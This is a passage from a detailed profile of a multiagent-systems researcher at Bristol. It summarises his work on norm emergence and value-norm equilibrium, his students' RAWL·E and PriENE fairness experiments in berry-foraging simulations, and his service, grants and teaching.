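Ajmeri kept supervising students in Raleigh after he moved. Singh's Multiagent Systems and Social AI Laboratory lists him as co-adviser to two of them. Rishabh Agrawal defended a master's thesis in 2021 on how explanations help norms emerge. Sz-Ting Tzeng, Singh's doctoral student, defended *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence* (Tzeng, 2023) in August 2023, almost three years after Ajmeri's postdoctoral post ended. Ajmeri's formal role, according to the university's library record, was external member of Tzeng's committee.

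One result of this arrangement was *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024), which appeared at AAMAS. Tzeng and her co-authors thought agents would do better if they could understand milder reactions as well as sanctions, so they built a framework called Nest with three kinds of communication: sanctions, tells and hints. For example, if a guest arrives at a party with a fever, the host might send him home, tell him he should have stayed there, or pointedly open a window.

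The researchers put Nest agents in a simulated pandemic and compared them with agents that lacked some of these abilities. Societies of Nest agents settled on norms faster, and the agents were more satisfied. In Poros, the agent that broke a norm explained why. Nest complements this by giving the people around that agent more ways to respond. But speed is a limited measure of success, since a society can agree quickly on a bad norm.

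The subject has since become more practical, as companies have begun to deploy AI agents that compete with one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) is about agents that pursue their own rewards at everyone else's expense, such as marketing agents that post misleading material.

### Value-norm equilibrium

In most of this research, either the norms or the values stay fixed while the agents adjust. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) asked how a society could keep norms and values aligned when both change. Their paper, *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and appeared in the Blue Sky track of AAMAS in Cyprus in May 2026.

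Ajmeri wrote this work with six co-authors, including his long-standing collaborators Singh and Murukannaiah. Another, Luis Nardin of Mines Saint-Étienne, had published a classification of sanctions with Ajmeri in 2016. The others are Marina De Vos of the University of Bath, near Bristol, Davide Dell'Anna of Utrecht University, and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin.

In their terms, a sociotechnical system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, so that people and their agents can follow the norms while acting on their values. This differs from equilibrium in game theory, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Ajmeri and his co-authors think a system can work well near equilibrium, and that some disobedience may be good for it.

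A system can be out of equilibrium because its members want different things or because its norms ignore some of them. People may also not know what they value until they have to act. The researchers illustrate the possible mismatches with cases from a pandemic:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated against their religious principles |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
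| A person's values and a norm | Someone objects to mandatory vaccination |
| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Counting violations would miss several of these cases, because the vaccinated believer and anyone who obeys only out of fear both comply with the norm. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want to combine several signals, including repeated violations, open challenges to a norm, falling trust in institutions and people's emotional reactions to enforcement. They look for patterns because a single violation may be noise. They also suggest that agents could deliberately test a norm by breaking it in a low-risk way and giving their reasons.

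The system would use these signals to calculate indices of misalignment for individuals, groups and the system as a whole, and track them over time. The group index would have to show when a norm suits the majority but not a minority, which an average could easily hide.

An organisation can correct a mismatch by changing its rules (norm revision), or people or their agents can reconsider their priorities (value reflection). Suppose Alice's colleagues start taking calls in meetings because several of them now care for elderly parents. The system could detect the pattern, trace it to the norm of silence and propose alternatives, such as an exception for urgent calls or a milder sanction. The staff would then deliberate and choose one. If Alice's agent repeatedly has no option that satisfies both the norm and her values, it could ask her whether being reachable still matters more to her than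 her colleagues' peace.

The organisation also has to decide when to act. The researchers propose two tipping points. At the first, a shift in values forces a change in the norms, for instance when people lose confidence that an organisation can keep them safe and stop following its rules. At the second, a norm becomes so familiar that it changes what people value. A system's norms become irrelevant if it adapts too slowly, but if it adapts too quickly, people can't coordinate because they no longer know what to expect.

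This is a research agenda. Ajmeri and his co-authors give no formula for alignment, no numbers for the tipping points and no experiment. They also point out that researchers lack a common way to represent norms, which are usually explicit, and values, which an observer often has to infer. Without a common representation, an index of the distance between norms and values has no clear meaning.

Value reflection raises another problem because the paper's stated aim includes influencing what members value. An organisation could use that to make people accept a bad rule instead of changing the rule. The researchers want people to stay involved and reflection to respect their autonomy, but they leave open how an agent would distinguish reflection from pressure. Olson's objection also applies here, because the office where even the cleaners disregard their own privacy is in equilibrium, and a system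 designed to maintain equilibrium would help keep it that way.

### Conferences, workshops and tutorials

Ajmeri has served the field in both strands of his postdoctoral work. In security, he was proceedings chair of HotSoS, a symposium on the science of security, in 2014, while still a doctoral student. A proceedings chair collects the final papers and prepares them for publication. In 2023, he co-chaired the whole symposium with Ryan Gabrys.

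In 2022 he co-chaired COINE, a workshop on coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics in multiagent systems. Its subject is very close to his own. Workshop chairs recruit reviewers, oversee the selection of papers and set the programme. His co-chairs, Andreasa Morris-Martin and Tony Savarimuthu, had both written surveys of how norms emerge among agents.

He also reviews papers for the large AI conferences as a member of their programme committees, which recommend which submissions to accept. Ajmeri served on the AAMAS committee every year from 2019 to 2025 and on the committee of AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, from 2020 to 2025. He also served on the committee of IJCAI, the international joint conference on AI, in five of those years, and on that of its European counterpart, ECAI, from 2023 to 2025. His published list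 of service includes no roles for 2026.

Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh have also taught the subject to other researchers. Their AAMAS tutorial (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh, 2020) covered the philosophy behind ethical sociotechnical systems, then how to specify and reason about them. A two-hour version followed in July 2023. According to the schedule in *Ethics in MAS* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2023), Singh presented the philosophical background and the law, Murukannaiah presented values and how to elicit them, and Ajmeri taught specification and reasoning. Ajmeri also had three minutes each for verification and emotions, two of the topics that *New Foundations* had left to future research.

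## The research group at Bristol and what its students have found

Ajmeri's group, Social AI and Multi-Agent Systems, is part of Bristol's School of Computer Science and the Intelligent Systems Labs, a federation of the university's AI, machine learning and data science units. According to the university, the group wants its systems to encourage helpful behaviour and produce fair outcomes.

Most of the group's members are doctoral students. The topics in the table below come from the group's membership list of November 2025, and the supervisors come from Ajmeri's list of March 2026.

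| Member | Topic | Supervisor besides Ajmeri |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Woodgate | Normative ethics | Paul Marshall |
| Daniel Collins | Responsibility | Conor Houghton |
| Alex Davies | Graphs and synthetic data | Telmo Silva Filho |
| Yining Yuan | Normative systems | Weiru Liu |
| Joseph Trevorrow | Value alignment | None listed |
| Kal Roberts | Reinforcement learning | Telmo Silva Filho |
| Vishal Joshi | Language-based agents, tabletop role-playing games | Kenton O'Hara |
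| Lucas Fadden | Not given | Ruzanna Chitchyan |
| Jono Vincent | Reinforcement learning | Not on Ajmeri's list |

Ajmeri is the main supervisor of the first five and co-supervises the next three. Fadden, who is taking a master's degree by research, appears only on the later list and may have joined after the earlier one was made. Neither list shows a completed doctorate. Davies may have finished his, since the group calls him a Doctoral Impact Fellow, but Ajmeri still lists him as a PhD student.

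### Jessica Woodgate and macro ethics

Woodgate's research is the closest to Ajmeri's own. She graduated in philosophy from the University of Sheffield in 2018. She says a growing interest in AI ethics led her to Bristol's MSc in computer science for graduates of other subjects. She started in September 2020, around the time Ajmeri arrived, and he supervised her project on applying philosophical principles to dilemmas involving several users. She then spent most of 2022 as a research assistant and began her doctorate that November. Her CV lists February 2027 as the doctorate's end date.

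A typical dilemma of this kind arises when a smart heating system serves a house whose residents want different temperatures. In micro ethics, a designer considers how the heating agent should decide. Macro ethics concerns how people govern the whole sociotechnical system, including whose comfort counts, who sets the rules and how a resident who is always cold can get them changed.

To govern such a system fairly, people need principles to reason with. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) surveyed those that computer scientists had already used, looking for rules from moral philosophy that a programmer could put into practice. They set aside broad themes such as transparency and privacy ("AI keystones") because a designer can use them to decide what to care about but not how to choose between two actions.

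Their classification is a tree with two main branches. Deontological theories are about rules, rights and duties. Teleological theories derive duties from what is good or desirable as an end, and they divide into consequentialism (which includes utilitarianism), egoism and virtue ethics. The tree in the 2022 preprint has 25 nodes, and the preprint sorts the research under twelve key principles, including maximin, "do no harm" and envy-freeness, under which nobody would rather have someone else's share. The final version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024 and covers 21 principles, according to Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*.

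The survey also sorts ethical agents by how they get their ethics. In a top-down design, programmers install the rules. In a bottom-up design, the agent learns from what people do, and a hybrid design combines the two.

Woodgate and Ajmeri found that researchers discussed utilitarianism much more than "do no harm" and, in many papers, invoked "deontology" or "consequentialism" without saying which version they meant. The only applied framework they list under maximin in the preprint is Ajmeri's own Elessar, which fits the label only loosely.

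The preprint covers 60 papers. Woodgate and Ajmeri found them by reading up to the first five pages of results from Google Scholar and the university library, then following citations. The first Google Scholar search returned 3.74 million results, so the selection depended heavily on how the search engine ranked them. The tree is a good guide to what computer scientists have tried, but a principle could be missing because few of them had heard of it.

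### RAWL·E: learning norms with maximin

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) share Olson's concern that a bottom-up agent will pick up bad norms along with good ones. Their AAAI conference paper, *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, presents agents called RAWL·E, which learn by trial and error but have maximin built in from the start.

The agents live in a small simulated world where they have to eat berries to survive. There are four agents and twelve berries on a grid, and a new berry grows whenever an agent eats one. Each agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. The researchers used two versions of this world, both of them unequal:

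- **Capabilities harvest.** Some berries are on the ground, where only short agents can see them, and others are in trees, where only tall agents can.
- **Allotment harvest.** Each agent can pick berries only in its own allotment, and some allotments have more than others.

At every step, a RAWL·E agent goes through the same cycle:

1. It observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry and the well-being of every agent. Well-being is the time an agent could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.
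2. It chooses an action with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. It receives a reward r from the environment, for instance for eating.
4. Its ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the society before and after the action, and produces a sanction F that the agent applies to itself.
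5. It adds the two together and uses the result, r′ = r + F, to train the network.
6. It records what it did and under what conditions, as a possible norm.

Maximin enters at the fourth step. With v for the lowest well-being in the society and ξ for the size of the sanction, the rule is:

F = ξ if v rises, 0 if v stays the same, −ξ if v falls

Woodgate and her co-authors compare the positive sanction to the happiness of helping someone and the negative one to guilt. In the experiments, ξ is 0.4.

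The paper describes the penalty in two ways. Under the formula, the agent loses 0.4 when the worst-off agent's position gets worse. In the description of the experiments, it loses 0.4 when it could have improved that position but did something else. The second version makes more sense in this world because everyone's health falls a little at every step. Under the formula, an agent would often lose 0.4 for hunger it could not relieve.

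The comparison society consisted of ordinary Q-network agents with no ethics module. These baseline agents also got a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry, so they had some reason to cooperate. To avoid favouring RAWL·E by giving it extra rewards, the researchers cut its reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8.

Suppose a well-fed agent is holding a berry and its neighbour is the worst-off in the society. These are the immediate rewards for its two options:

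| Agent | Eat the berry | Throw it to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| RAWL·E | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

The baseline agent gets twice as much reward for eating as for throwing, while the RAWL·E agent gets more than twice as much for throwing as for eating. Part of this difference comes from the RAWL·E agent's lower reward for eating, which was meant to make the comparison fairer but also reduces the incentive to be selfish.

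A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents share it, which in a society of four means all of them. One norm that emerged among RAWL·E agents was to throw a berry when the agent's health was high, its supply of berries was medium and a neighbour's well-being was low. RAWL·E societies used such cooperative norms 82% more often than baseline societies in the capabilities harvest and 59% more often in the allotments.

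These norms are simpler than those in Ajmeri's earlier work. They don't specify whom the agent owes the berry to, so nobody can hold the agent to account for keeping it. They record habits that the agents have come to share, and an agent doesn't consult them when it acts.

The researchers ran each society 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps each time. The table gives the averages. It shows inequality as the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

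| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

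Under RAWL·E, the worst-off agent's well-being was higher by about a third in the capabilities harvest and by half in the allotments. Total well-being also rose in both worlds. RAWL·E societies survived longer too, but Woodgate and colleagues class that effect as negligible in size.

The worst-off agent also ate slightly more berries in RAWL·E societies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either world. Well-being includes the berries in an agent's bag, so a thrown berry raises the receiver's score before the receiver eats it. The researchers also used the sanction to train RAWL·E agents to raise well-being. The experiment shows that the agents learned to do this, but it gives less evidence that the hungriest agent got more to eat.

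The published settings also conflict with the reported results. Agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so even an agent that never ate would lose only 0.5 in 50 steps and would still be alive. But the societies survived for fewer than 50 steps on average, and a run ends early only when every agent is dead. At least one of the published settings must therefore differ from what the researchers used. The code is public, so someone could check.

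Woodgate and her co-authors acknowledge that their worlds are very simple. They also point out that adding ethics to the reward puts it on the same scale as food, so a large enough reward for eating would outweigh the guilt.

RAWL·E partly answers Olson, since its agents would still favour the worst-off in a society where nobody else did. But the researchers also decided what well-being is. This is easy in a world of berries, but in the imagined office where even the cleaners disregard their own privacy, someone would first have to decide that their privacy counts.

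### PriENE: combining several principles

The RAWL·E experiment had only one baseline, so it couldn't show whether maximin itself made the difference or whether any concern for others would have done as well. In a three-page AAMAS paper, *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) compared several principles and proposed PriENE, a way of combining them.

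They combine the principles because any single one sometimes gives a bad answer. A utilitarian agent may treat a minority unfairly because the majority gains more. Maximin can give up a higher total, as it did with Bob's casual call, and an egalitarian agent can reduce inequality by making the best-off poorer without helping anyone.

A PriENE agent learns much as a RAWL·E agent does, but it gives itself a sanction for each of three principles. The utilitarian sanction depends on whether total well-being rose or fell, and the maximin sanction depends on whether the well-being of the worst-off rose or fell. The egalitarian sanction depends on whether the sum of everyone's distances from the average well-being shrank or grew. The agent adds the mean of the three sanctions to its ordinary reward, which represents a fourth principle, egoism.

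For example, suppose three agents have well-being of 2, 5 and 8, and the best-off can either gain a point or give one to the worst-off. With 1 for an improvement and −1 for a deterioration, the sanctions are:

| Action | Result | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain a point | 2, 5, 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Give a point away | 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The principles disagree about the first action, so their sanctions cancel out and the agent judges it only by its own interest. The second action earns a clear bonus. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways to combine the sanctions, such as making the result negative if any principle objects. Under that rule, the agent would be penalised for gaining the point.

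They tested PriENE in a third berry world, where each agent can harvest only one colour of berry and some colours are more plentiful. They ran it 1,000 times, for up to 200 steps, with five kinds of society. The scores here are for the berries agents accumulated.

| Society | Total | Highest | Lowest | Inequality | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriENE | 78.64 | 35.00 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 106.85 |
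| Maximin | 79.51 | 37.95 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 42.90 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Egoist | 69.12 | 35.48 | 2.06 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 29.28 | 3.23 | 0.38 | 94.83 |

PriENE had the lowest inequality and survived longest, though by very small margins. Its strength is that it did fairly well on every measure. The egalitarian society did more for its worst-off member but had the lowest total. The maximin society had the highest total but did little for its worst-off member.

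Surprisingly, maximin agents, which were trained to help the worst-off agent, left it with 2.09 berries, hardly more than the 2.06 it had among egoists. This fits the RAWL·E experiment, where the worst-off agent's gain in berries wasn't significant either. The utilitarian agents also missed their aim, which was to get the highest total. One possible reason is that each sanction depends only on whether things got better or worse, so a utilitarian agent gets the same bonus for a tiny increase in the total as for a huge one.

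Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary. They report no significance tests or measures of spread, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance. Every agent in a society also followed the same principles and could see how well everyone else was doing. The researchers next want to try mixed societies and agents that must infer others' well-being from local observations.

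In the rest of her doctorate, Woodgate also plans to address moral disagreement between reasonable people. An agent with one built-in doctrine may impose it on people who reject it, and averaging several doctrines doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose which ones to include. She wants to study how context should affect that choice, and how agents can take stakeholders' beliefs into account and explain their own decisions.

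Woodgate has started working on explanations with Collins, Yuan and Ajmeri. Their paper *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, accepted for presentation at the 2026 COIN workshop, separates three ideas that people often conflate. A system is transparent if an observer can get information about it, interpretable if the observer can make sense of that information, and explainable if someone can communicate the reasons for its behaviour.

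They warn that more transparency isn't always better. In research they cite, agents that knew who belonged to their own "tribe" cooperated more with its members and turned against outsiders. This finding complicates the case for Poros, whose agents always explained themselves.

### Responsibility and graphs

Daniel Collins also wants agents to cooperate, but he takes his ideas from psychology. In *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Collins (2025) describes two methods he developed with Houghton and Ajmeri.

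Svoie gives agents moods. Each agent has a fixed attitude to its own welfare and that of others, but recent results can push it away from that attitude. After doing badly, it is more likely to spitefully try to beat its opponent by as much as possible, and after doing well, it is more likely to avoid inequality. Collins tested this in Colored Trails, a negotiation game. Populations with moods had significantly less inequality than those without, even though some of the moods were spiteful. He hypothesized that an agent whose attitude can change does less lasting damage than one that always follows a harmful attitude.

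The other method concerns what Collins calls implicit responsibility, the tendency to help when helping is easy and carries little risk. His agents penalise themselves when they pass up such a chance. RAWL·E agents apply a similar penalty, but theirs depends on who is worst off rather than on how easy it is to help. In a foraging world, Collins's agents needed less experience than ordinary learners to find the best cooperative strategy.

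Collins had designed that world so that sharing could benefit everyone, and he wrote rules specifically for it that determine when a responsibility arises. He says the findings need further testing. One obstacle is that researchers tend to test each method in a separate world. EnvCraft, which the University of Bristol lists among the group's 2025 publications, is a framework for studying incentives to help others in environments built from interchangeable parts.

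Alex Davies studies machine learning on graphs, which are networks of points and connections, and his research has little to do with ethics. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and a social network is a graph of people and friendships. Researchers often train a model on a large dataset and then adapt it to a task where data is scarce. This is hard to do across different kinds of graph because their points hold different information. A model trained on atoms described by their atomic numbers can't process data about people described by their biographies.

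Davies, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Topology Only Pre-Training*, got round this by hiding the details during the first stage of training. They gave every point and connection identical values, so the model could learn only from the shape of each graph. They trained it on slightly altered copies of each graph, for instance with some connections missing, to give copies of the same graph similar descriptions. They put the details back when they adapted the model to a particular task.

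In 75% of experiments, the pre-trained models did significantly better than models trained only on the task itself. For 79% of the molecular tests, training first on graphs that weren't molecules worked better than training first on molecules. Davies and colleagues conclude that a variety of shapes can matter more than a close match to the task. They expect that training on shapes and details together would still do better where data is plentiful.

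The paper has since appeared in the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*. Davies, Ajmeri and Silva Filho have also compared ways of generating artificial social networks, and a 2026 workshop paper by Davies, Ajmeri and others is about how language models represent numbers.

### Grants and teaching

Ajmeri's longest completed project at Bristol was Equitable Privacy, which ran from September 2022 to February 2026. The University of Bristol lists Awais Rashid and Genevieve Liveley as its principal investigators and Ajmeri as one of three co-investigators. From October 2021 to June 2022, he was one of five principal investigators on a project about therapeutic products for people living with dementia. The researchers wanted to develop a soft robotic device that could sense and respond to its user.

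His role in the AI for Collective Intelligence hub is less clear. The hub studies how AI can help large groups of people and devices act together, in areas such as pandemics, finance and city design. According to the University of Bristol's *Funding award* (2024), the hub received £12 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and is directed by Seth Bullock. It is due to run until January 2029.

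Ajmeri acknowledges funding from the hub's grant in both the RAWL·E and PriENE papers. *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (2024), the hub's research strategy, lists him second of 18 authors, after Bullock, but this doesn't indicate a senior role because everyone after Bullock is in alphabetical order. He is clearly a funded participant, but his university research profile doesn't include the hub among his projects, and his formal title, if he has one, is uncertain.

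From 2021/22 to 2023/24, Ajmeri taught imperative and functional programming alongside his courses on artificial intelligence and applied data science. *Research Groups*, a directory of AI research at Bristol, lists him among the staff of the university's doctoral training centre in Practice-Oriented AI.
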